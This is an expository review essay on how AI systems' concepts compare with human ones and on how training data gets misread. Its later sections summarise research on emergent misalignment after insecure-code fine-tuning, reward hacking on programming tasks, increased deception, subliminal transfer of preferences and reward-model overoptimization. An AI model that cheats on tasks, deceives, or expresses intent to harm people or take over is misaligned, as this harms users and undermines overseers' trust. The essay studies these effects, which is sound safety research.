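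Using several scales may still bring a classifier's concepts somewhat closer to human ones, because it discourages reliance on fine patterns that people can't see. But reasonable-looking mistakes are poor evidence that a system makes no unreasonable ones.

### Categories in language models

We might expect language models to do better, since they learn from words that people chose. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 of them with people's ratings from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People had rated how typical each of 1,049 items was of its category, such as a chair of furniture or a robin of birds, across 34 categories.

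Shani and colleagues used a standard algorithm to sort each model's lists of numbers, one list per item, into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored how well the groups matched the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance, and scores averaged about 0.55 at the best layer. Size didn't help much. BERT-large, which has 340 million weights and reads a whole sentence at once, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger. Some much older and simpler methods for turning words into numbers scored close to recent models.

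A similar pattern appeared during training. In one model, OLMo-7B, most of the match with human categories emerged in roughly the first tenth of training, and it improved only slowly after that. Rough categories seem to be among the easier things to learn from text.

The models did much worse within categories. People think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. To test whether a model makes the same distinction, Shani and colleagues measured how close its numbers for "robin" and "penguin" were to its numbers for "bird". For most models, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, though for BERT it was 0.38.

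They also asked how economical the categories were. Their measure adds two costs:

total cost = bits kept about which item it is + average squared distance of items from the centre of their group

If eight animals form two groups of four, knowing an animal's group narrows eight possibilities to four, which is 1 bit of information. Four pairs would keep 2 bits, but the animals in each pair could be more alike, which would lower the second part of the score. The groups the algorithm found in the models' numbers had a lower total score than human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less compact categories because these help them reason flexibly.

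This conclusion may depend heavily on the method. The distances come from the models' internal numbers, and the sorting algorithm looks for groups that make those distances small. Human categories were not chosen this way, so they would probably score worse even if people compressed as much as models do. The weak results on typical birds are more convincing, though they also depend on one simple way of reading the numbers. A model can place "robin" and "penguin" about equally near "bird" and still correctly explain which is more typical. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test the leading commercial models, whose internal numbers are not public.

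### Concepts that involve a body

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) gives some support to the idea that more capable models come closer to human concepts. It compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 4,442 words. Both models agreed closely with people on features such as a word's emotional tone. They agreed less on features tied to the senses and movement, though GPT-4 came closer than GPT-3.5. GPT-4's gains were associated with its extra training on images and seemed to extend to touch, so the improvement may have come more from a new kind of data than from greater ability.

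Later models still had trouble with bodily responses. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment*, Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash how beautiful 347 images were, which emotions they evoked and where in the body a person might feel a response. More than 500 people had earlier answered the same kinds of question.

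The models' beauty ratings followed people's closely but were higher. An image that people rated 5 out of 9 got about 6.2 from the models. For both people and models, higher beauty ratings went with more joy and admiration and less disgust. But people tended to report a sensation in the upper abdomen when they found an image beautiful, and most of the models' answers did not show this link. Instead, those answers had lower ratings for sensation in the hands and feet when an image was beautiful.

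Like Durstewitz's word associations, the beauty ratings show that models can come close to the human average. The results for bodily sensations suggest what a learner may miss if it knows those sensations only from descriptions. People seldom write down where in the stomach they felt something while watching a sunset, so there may be very little text to learn it from.

### The rules behind correct answers

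Researchers can use puzzles to test whether a model and a person reached the same answer by the same concept. The best-known set is ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is an easier set built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found a large gap between GPT-4 and people on ConceptARC.

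Two years later, a model could solve as many puzzles as people, at least when it received the grids as text. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 puzzles. At its best, o3 solved 77%, compared with 73% for people. But Beger and colleagues also had the models state their rules, and judged whether each rule used the concept the puzzle's designers intended.

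One puzzle removes the top and bottom objects from a grid and leaves the rest, and a person described it that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and delete the first two. This rule fitted every example, much as the circle rule fits 2, 4, 8, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. The numbers were only labels for the colours, and nobody meant their order to matter.

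About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. People's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes, while the models' more often mentioned cells, rows and values.

The gap could be smaller than it looks. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules behind another 19% or so of people's correct answers. If all of those rules were also unintended, which seems unlikely, the human figure would be about 26%. More importantly, people saw coloured pictures, while the models received numbers. A person solving the puzzles from rows of digits might also sort by digit. Since the models and people didn't get quite the same data, we can't tell from the models' rules whether they would interpret the same data differently from people.

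When the models received pictures instead, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles, even with software tools, but stated the intended rule for 40%. It had often found the human concept but applied it incorrectly. Judging a model by its correct answers alone can therefore make its concepts look more or less human than they are.

Newer models have replaced all three of these, and Beger and colleagues did not judge the newer models' rules. Scores on the original ARC puzzles now exceed human level, so it is more important to check which rules models use to reach their answers. *PotARCin* (2026) tests in five ways whether a model has grasped a puzzle's rule, and only one of them is producing the right grid.

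In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models ten test grids for each puzzle instead of one to three. A model that has found the right rule should solve all ten. They wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles and tested models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles but all ten for only 23%. It may often have found a rule that was nearly right, or found the right rule but made mistakes applying it.

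Mondorf and colleagues trained a much smaller network only on these puzzles, and its results suggest that the number of examples matters a lot. It fully solved 2% of the puzzles with three examples of each rule and 58% with 24. Reviewers had checked that three examples were enough for a person to infer each rule. The network, which had none of a person's expectations about objects and containers, needed more examples to rule out other possible rules.

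Mondorf and colleagues also measured which puzzles the models represented as similar. They took a puzzle, a second with the same label and a third with a different label, and counted how often the model represented the first as closer to the second than to the third. Chance would give 50%. In one of the later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, the figure was 73% when the label was the operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, and 65% when it was the designers' concept, such as "inside and outside".

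The model's concepts may still be similar to human ones. Recolouring and moving are human concepts too, and people might also have put the recolouring puzzles together, but nobody asked them to sort the same puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues add that they haven't shown that the models use these groupings when solving puzzles.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Most of these comparisons measure models against a human standard. Chess is different because programs play it far better than people do. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without any human games. If it has concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them.

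Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for such concepts inside the program. AlphaZero represents a chess position as a long list of numbers. The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of these lists, so a position can have more or less of it. They looked for candidate directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it had considered and rejected.

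They then discarded most of the candidates. To filter for novelty, they kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than games between people. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and kept the concept if this helped the weaker version find the right moves in new positions.

Finally, they tested four top grandmasters. Each tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to some puzzles, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles. Nobody had given them a definition, so they had to form the concept from examples. AlphaZero's moves often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or broke a rule of thumb that strong players usually follow.

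The study was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice or from learning to expect surprising moves. Even so, it is a good reason to distinguish concepts people don't have from concepts they can't learn. Olah had hoped that people could absorb such a program's abstractions with effort, and they seem able to learn at least some of them. The study also answers, at least for chess, Filan's doubt about whether looking inside a game-playing program could teach people anything new.

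Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples, so we can't infer from the grandmasters' success what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The discarded concepts may have included both noise and ideas too intricate to teach with a few examples.

### Vision, language and games

Olah's curve describes vision better than language. Image classifiers first became more like the primate visual system and then less like it, though training on human judgements can reverse some of that divergence. It is less clear that the divergence has anything to do with surpassing human performance. Classifiers matched people on ImageNet, but o3, a much broader system, was still far behind people on simple puzzles presented as pictures.

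There is no good evidence that language models' concepts move closer to human ones, or further away, as the models become more capable. Small, old models already had roughly human categories, and the larger models whose internals researchers could examine were not clearly better. The finer distinctions may be missing, or may be present in a form that simple measurements don't detect. Evidence about the most capable language models comes almost entirely from their outputs, because only their developers can examine their internals.

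AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system beyond human level, but chess has fixed rules that give everyone the same pieces and the same goal. AlphaZero also learned without human data, unlike a language model. That difference may shrink as language models learn more from their own attempts at problems, since this kind of training ties them less closely to human methods. For skills learned this way, chess may be a better guide than categories from the 1970s.

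## Which reading training selects when the data allow several

The models compared so far had already finished training. To see how training leads a model to one reading over another, researchers need cases where people know what the data were meant to teach and a later test shows that the model learned something else. The early cases came from image classifiers and game-playing programs, and most of the recent ones have come from language models.

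### Mislabelled photographs that taught the right labels

Many researchers treated the invisible changes that make classifiers mislabel photographs as exploiting a glitch. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, suspected instead that the slight changes add patterns that really do go with the wrong label. They tested this as follows:

1. Give every photograph a new label by a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog becomes a "cat".
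2. Change each dog very slightly, until an ordinary classifier calls it a cat.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on these photographs and their new labels.
4. Test it on normal photographs with the normal labels.

A person who learned from this collection would conclude that "cat" means dog, and would then get normal photographs wrong. The new classifier labeled 43.7% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get 10%. When Ilyas and colleagues picked the new labels at random, so that the visible shapes were almost useless for predicting them, the classifier got 63.3% right. A classifier with ordinary training got 95.3% right. On a simplified version of ImageNet, the three figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

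Under the fixed rule, both the visible dog and the invisible pattern fit the training labels, and the classifier relied heavily on the pattern. It probably learned something from the visible shapes too, which would explain why it did worse than with random labels.

Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the training loss. Suppose the label y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and f(x) is a number that measures some feature of the picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst small change to every picture. Say that ear shape and a faint texture both average 0.8, and that small changes can lower the average by 0.1 for ear shape and by 1 for texture. Ear shape is robust because its average is still 0.7 after the attack. Texture is not, because its average falls to −0.2, which means it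 now tends to indicate the wrong animal. But ordinary training involves no attacker, so both features lower the loss equally well.

The researchers also changed the reading by altering the photographs so that only the features used by a tamper-resistant classifier still predicted the label. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a classifier that was fairly hard to fool.

Some of these errors come from blind spots in one particular set of weights, not from a real pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and distinguishes them from errors that do come from real patterns.

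### A coin at the end of every level

Unlike a classifier, a program that plays a game has an obvious goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained programs to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points.

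The researchers then put the coin in random places. The program was still good at avoiding the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the program kept its skills in the new levels but didn't pursue the goal its designers intended.

The rule "go to the wall" also fitted the training levels, because the coin had always been next to a wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the program went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. But the part of the system that estimates future points gave its highest estimates just to the left of the wall. Two parts of the same system had therefore learned to track different stand-ins for the coin from the same levels.

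In another experiment, the program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training made colour a better guide than shape, so the preference must have come from its inductive bias. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that are simpler than the intended goal or that occur more often. One program was trained in mazes where keys were scarce, and it earned points only for opening chests. In mazes with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

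Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the program's choice of goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the program to find coins anywhere. A similar fix was harder in a maze where the program had to find cheese that always lay in the top right corner. The program kept relying on the location until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area. In both cases, someone has to think of the other rule before they can add examples that exclude it.

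### Insecure code and the class on security

Language models have many more readings available, because they have already learned from human text how all sorts of people talk and behave. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with code that contained security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes said, in response to questions unrelated to code, that it wanted to harm people or take over the world. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published the work.

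The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had picked for eliciting interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Fine-tuning on those examples did not make the model broadly misaligned. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) points out that the answers in the two sets were identical and only the requests differed.

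If fine-tuning taught a model only which code to write, the control set and the original set should have taught it the same thing. The difference must come from what the model took the code to imply in each setting. A programmer who puts a security hole in a customer's website without mentioning it is careless or malicious, while one who writes the same hole for a class is doing what the teacher asked.

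Bayes' theorem shows how strong that evidence could be. Suppose a trustworthy programmer leaves a serious hole in ordinary work 1 time in 100 and a malicious one does so 1 time in 2. Each insecure answer to an ordinary request then multiplies the odds of malice by 50. After four of them, odds of a million to one against malice become about 6 to 1 in favour. If the insecure code is requested for a class, both programmers write it almost every time, so even thousands of examples leave the odds where they were. A language model needn't do this calculation, but it has learned to predict text by many kinds of author, so becoming more like a malicious one would lower its loss on the insecure answers to ordinary requests and not on the code requested for a class.

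Giordani looked for the difference inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba. For each example, he calculated how training on it would change the model's weights. The changes were in similar directions for examples from the same set, but often in unrelated or opposite directions for examples from different sets. Giordani had first subtracted an average from each change, which can by itself make two groups look opposed, so the similarity within each set is the more reliable finding.

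The classroom control may have been less harmless than it looked. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) tested a model fine-tuned on the classroom version and found no broad misalignment under its usual instructions. When the line "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity" was added, the model gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model never did. So the classroom requests seem to have confined some of the bad behaviour to classroom contexts without preventing it altogether.

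### Changing what the answers imply

Tan and colleagues turned this effect into a method. They rewrote a set of maths answers in Spanish and in capital letters, so that a model trained on them learned both habits. Then they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every training example and removed it for the test. The model trained this way answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

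With one test instruction, a small Qwen model trained in the first way gave capitalised English in 75% of its answers, and one trained in the second way gave uncapitalised Spanish in 96%. Neither kind of answer had appeared in the training data. The researchers call the added line an inoculation prompt. They argue that it makes one of the habits unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

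The same method worked on insecure code. When each training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code but gave very few misaligned answers elsewhere. A similar-looking line that didn't mention the bad behaviour didn't have this effect, so the effect depended on what the line meant.

Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when MacDiarmid and colleagues studied reward hacking, which is getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways. When the models were told in the instructions that cheating was acceptable, they still cheated, but they misbehaved much less in other ways. A person could see the logic in this, since bluffing at poker doesn't make someone a liar when the rules allow it.

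Framing can matter even without training. In an experiment in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a model saw eight pieces of bad financial advice before answering unrelated questions. Of the scored answers, 32.4% were misaligned when the advice appeared as demonstrations of how to answer, compared with 0.7% when the same text appeared as documents. With risky advice about sports, the figures were 33.8% and 1.0%.

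The author implied by the training data needn't be malicious. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. A human reader might also guess from the names that the text was old, but probably wouldn't start describing the telegraph as a recent invention.

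### How reliable the effect is

Later work suggests that emergent misalignment is less universal than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models, fine-tuning each on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. They ran everything twice with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion), were clearly more misaligned after the insecure code in both runs. Three others showed the effect in only one run.

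In this study larger models were more susceptible, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation between size and susceptibility across eight open models and thirteen datasets. It found that deception increased fairly consistently, while other kinds of bad behaviour varied a lot. Tan and colleagues had produced the effect in a Qwen model with only 32 billion weights, but they tested it on the eight original questions, on which misaligned answers were most common.

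*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that seemingly minor properties of the data can decide the result. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned and then aligned again over repeated cycles.

The scoring is also somewhat noisy because another language model usually judges which answers are misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 of these judgements with a person's and found a correlation of only about 0.6. That is good enough to detect a rise in misaligned answers from almost none to 20%, but not to rank models that differ by a percentage point or two.

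### Numbers that pass on a preference

A person who saw the insecure code could at least guess what was wrong with it. In what Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning, people can find nothing in the data at all. The procedure is simple:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. Throw out any answer that contains anything but numbers.
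3. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers that remain.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

When Tan and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and about 30,000 lists, the share of "owl" answers rose from about 10% to 25%. Cloud and colleagues found that the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and the student start from the same weights. If the numbers contained a hidden code that any good reader could break, the effect would not depend on shared starting weights.

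A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows the mathematical reason. The model's liking for owls is a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. Both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 1, which raises its number output to 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match that output. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so they rise together and stop at 0.5 each. The student ends up with half of the teacher's liking for owls, even though it was trained only on numbers.

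A network that started from different random weights might connect the two tasks differently. If its numbers depended on b − a, training it to match the same output would give a = −0.5 and b = 0.5, which would weaken its preference for owls.

Cloud and colleagues proved a general version. Let Δ be a small change that turned the starting weights into the teacher's, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The argument, for a student that minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, has three steps:

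1. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ.
2. Gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights to lower the loss, therefore moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.
3. To see whether this step goes the teacher's way, multiply it by Δ entry by entry and add up the results:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖²

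The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. Whatever the inputs are about, the student's first step therefore always goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs in question. But if the student starts from other weights, its table J is different, the right-hand side no longer contains a square, and the step can go toward the teacher or away from it.

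Cloud and colleagues showed this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the experiment. The network had extra outputs that nobody trained. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and its extra outputs changed as a side effect. A student with the same starting weights then learned to copy only those extra outputs, on pictures of random noise. It picked up some of the teacher's ability to recognise digits without seeing a digit or a label.

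The theorem covers one small step, while real fine-tuning takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that nothing guarantees the later steps will continue in the teacher's direction, particularly if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. The theorem also gives only the direction of the effect, not its size, which may be tiny.

Experiments on language models suggest that how strongly preferences pass from one model to another depends on details of the training method. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the addition can be. Preferences passed on best at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

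The student's preference also depended on seeing familiar text in the test. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves, with an opening line identifying the student as ChatGPT. When the test included the same line, 97.9% of the student's answers about animals mentioned wolves. When the line identified the student as Qwen instead, 0.9% did.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found that full fine-tuning failed to pass on preferences in three different models. In a further comparison, plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of its steps, but only the students trained with an adaptive optimiser reliably acquired the preference. The choice of optimiser determined what else the students learned, even though the data and the final loss were nearly the same.

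### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a narrow set of examples should change a model so broadly. They make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Simplicity: a broad change is easier to learn than a narrow one | A few examples of good behaviour elsewhere should keep the change narrow |
| Inferred author: the model becomes more like whoever would write such data | The same answers should teach different things when the request changes |
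| Erosion: fine-tuning undoes earlier safety training | The model should come to resemble its own earlier, untrained-for-safety version |
| Distance: training affects whatever resembles the training data | Questions more like the training examples should get worse answers |
| Chance: training happens to land on one of several solutions | Repeating the same training with another seed should often change the result |

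One reason training favors simpler readings is that they can require smaller changes to the weights. Suppose a model's tendency to do harm is s + c when someone asks for code and s otherwise. Training on insecure code raises s + c from 0 to 1. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, to 0.5, so the model also acquires half of that tendency on every other subject. Raising only c to 1 would have fitted the examples just as well, but the sum of the squared changes would have been twice as large. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that broad misalignment is easier to produce than narrow misalignment. The coin example also fits this explanation, since a few exceptions were enough to change what the program learned.

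The same toy model can explain the inoculation prompt. If an instruction to be evil already supplies the whole 1, the examples leave nothing to correct and s stays at 0. The request from a security class could work the same way. So the control may show only that training changes a model less when the answer was already likely, and it doesn't prove that a model infers what kind of author it is imitating.

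Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also gave some misaligned answers. Popular tastes had no such effect. This result is harder to explain without supposing that the model infers an author behind the data, because the examples contained no harm that could spread to other answers. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model moved away from its usual role as a helpful assistant. The instruction to be evil reduced the effect here as well.

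*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) tested the idea of a role more directly. Its models learned a behaviour, such as reward hacking, while playing a role, such as a playful mentor or a competitor. In some runs, the researchers first trained the model to write in that role much as it usually writes. This made the later behaviour spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking by the competitor, a measure of how confined the behaviour was to the role fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. We would expect this if training changes a character and the change affects whatever the model does in a similar character.

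Li and colleagues reject this explanation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each test question was to the average for the training examples. Closer questions got worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The models included Qwen3.5-27B, from 2026. Distance made no difference when the researchers instead told a model to be evil. They conclude that fine-tuning doesn't switch a model to an evil character.

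This is good evidence against a complete switch but weaker evidence against a partial one, since a model could take on a character more fully in settings that resemble the ones where it learned it. Li and colleagues also recast the same content in a different format, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. It fell even when they turned insecure code into advice, which distance alone does not easily explain, because the test questions look more like requests for advice than for code.

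Giordani argues for erosion by comparing three versions of one model. The version fine-tuned on insecure code assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as the version from before any safety training, while the safety-trained version assigned it a much lower one. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, which is also consistent with erosion, though they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Erosion alone doesn't explain why fine-tuning on secure code did much less damage, so something about the insecure code must also have mattered.

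Chance plays some part. Schreiber and Goldstein trained Llama-3.1-70B on insecure code with two different seeds. The average alignment score fell by about 1 point out of 10 in one run and about 2 in the other, and only the second drop was statistically significant. But the results aren't entirely random. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the speed of training at each stage and found no meaningful difference in outcomes. In most cases, the better a model fitted the bad examples, the more misaligned it became elsewhere.

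*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that how strongly a model shows a trait on the subject it was trained on often predicts how much the trait will spread to other subjects. The method converts the percentage of answers that show the trait on each subject into a position on a bell curve, where 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. It then fits a straight line that predicts the second subject's position from the first's. If the line for some pair of subjects were "half the first position, minus 1", a trait that appeared in 84% of answers on the first subject would appear in about 31% on the second. Such a line would predict poorly if chance decided most of the outcome.

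The timing of misalignment is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model infers a malicious author. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models at intervals during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the insecure coding before any misalignment became detectable. If each example were strong evidence of malice, misalignment should appear about as early as the insecure coding. It may begin early but take time to grow large enough to measure. Or the model may learn the task first and then, with further training, get a slightly lower loss from a broader change.

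None of these explanations has to cover every case. Simplicity seems enough to explain the coin result. In language models, it seems most likely that human text supplies the characters and ease of learning determines how far a model moves towards one of them. The shared starting weights explain subliminal learning without either factor.

### Whether a person might have drawn the same reading

Of these cases, the coin is the one where the program's reading is most like a human's. A newcomer to CoinRun who saw only that the score went up at the end of each level could easily think the aim was to reach the end, as it is in many games. But people would probably notice the coin, because they already know that coins are worth collecting. The program didn't have that experience, and "go right" was a good guess from the data it had.

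The invisible patterns in photographs are more alien, but not completely. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people tried to guess which labels a computer would give to images made to fool it. They beat chance on most of the images. This shows that people can partly predict the machine's answer, but not that they would have given it themselves. The patterns aren't arbitrary either, since different networks seem to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on their relabelled photographs, and the kinds that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by images designed for another network. This is some evidence that machines converge with each other, but not that they converge with people.

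Subliminal learning is the strongest candidate for an alien reading of data. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), just shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, so they don't seem to carry a message in any ordinary sense. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction to hate owls stopped a student from picking up a preference for owls, as did an instruction to love them, but an instruction to love birds didn't. They suspect that the student learns a readiness to say "owl" rather than a fondness for anything.

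Models fine-tuned on insecure code appear to interpret it using human concepts. Anyone who discovered that a contractor had been hiding security holes in clients' websites would think worse of the contractor's character, and might expect the contractor to lie about other things. The models' answers suggest that they make the same connection. But a person wouldn't apply the conclusion to themselves. An apprentice told to copy the contractor's code would learn something about the contractor and could remain as kind as before. Fine-tuning has no separate place to store what the examples reveal about someone else, because it changes the same weights that produce the model's own behaviour. A model can therefore share our idea of malice, apply it to the data much as we would, and become malicious itself.

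## How much a difference in reading matters, and whether it can be corrected

A slightly wrong idea of what people want can do little harm when a system uses it to choose between two lunches, but it may do a lot more when a system searches a million plans for the one that best fits that idea. The amount of extra harm depends mainly on the kind of mistake.

### How a harder search enlarges an error

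Researchers call a measurable or learned stand-in for what people want a proxy. Suppose a company hires whoever does best on a test. An applicant's score U is their true ability V plus an error X, which comes from luck on the day:

U = V + X

Suppose a score is the sum of ability, V, and luck, X, which are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. This is the bell curve with an average of 0 and about two thirds of its values between −1 and 1. We can't tell from a high score whether ability or luck contributed more, so on average each contributes half.

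| Applicants | Average score of the person hired | Average true ability of the person hired | Average true ability if the company could see it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the company searches harder, the gap between the score and the truth grows from 1.09 to 2.29. But it also hires a better person, who is always about 71% as good as the best it could have found. Searching harder therefore doesn't make every imperfect proxy harmful.

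Suppose the marking software also has a fault that adds a random number of points, between zero and a million, to the score of 1 applicant in 1,000. The average true ability of the person hired changes as follows.

| Applicants | Without the fault | With the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A company that tried the software on ten applicants at a time would probably be happy with it. With 10,000 applicants, the company would almost always hire someone with a faulty score, who would be no better on average than an applicant picked at random.

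### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a more general version of this result. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, which means that, as x grows, the chance of the error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while gains and losses on financial markets are heavy-tailed.

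Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, in a slightly stronger sense, and independent of the true value, which has a much lighter tail. If someone accepts only options that score above a cutoff and keeps raising the cutoff, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options, so the search gains nothing.

For example, an option could score 8 with a true value of 4 and an error of 4, or with a true value of 0 and an error of 8. If true values and errors both follow a standard normal distribution, the even split is about 9 million times as common, because one very extreme value is much rarer than two fairly extreme ones. If the frequency of large errors instead falls only in proportion to 1/x³, where x is the error's size, an error of 8 is just 8 times rarer than an error of 4. A true value of 4 is still about 3,000 times rarer than a true value of 0, so the all-error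 combination is now about 370 times as common as the even split.

This matters for a standard way of fine-tuning language models. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate an answer, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence to keep the language model close to its original version.

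This penalty may not help if the score is heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's answers score above t with probability 1/t². Changing the model to give such answers with probability 1/t raises its average score by more than 1, however large t is. But the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.036 for t = 100 and only 0.0008 for t = 10,000. In the second case, the model gives its usual kind of answer 9,999 times in 10,000, and its average score is higher because the reward model wildly overrates the one remaining answer. If the answers' true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed.

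Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores. They had two small open models score tens of thousands of texts, and the scores seemed mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. They then searched for meaningless text with a very high score. Using the best example they found in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of more than 13, because the text was so improbable, and would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and future reward models could be different.

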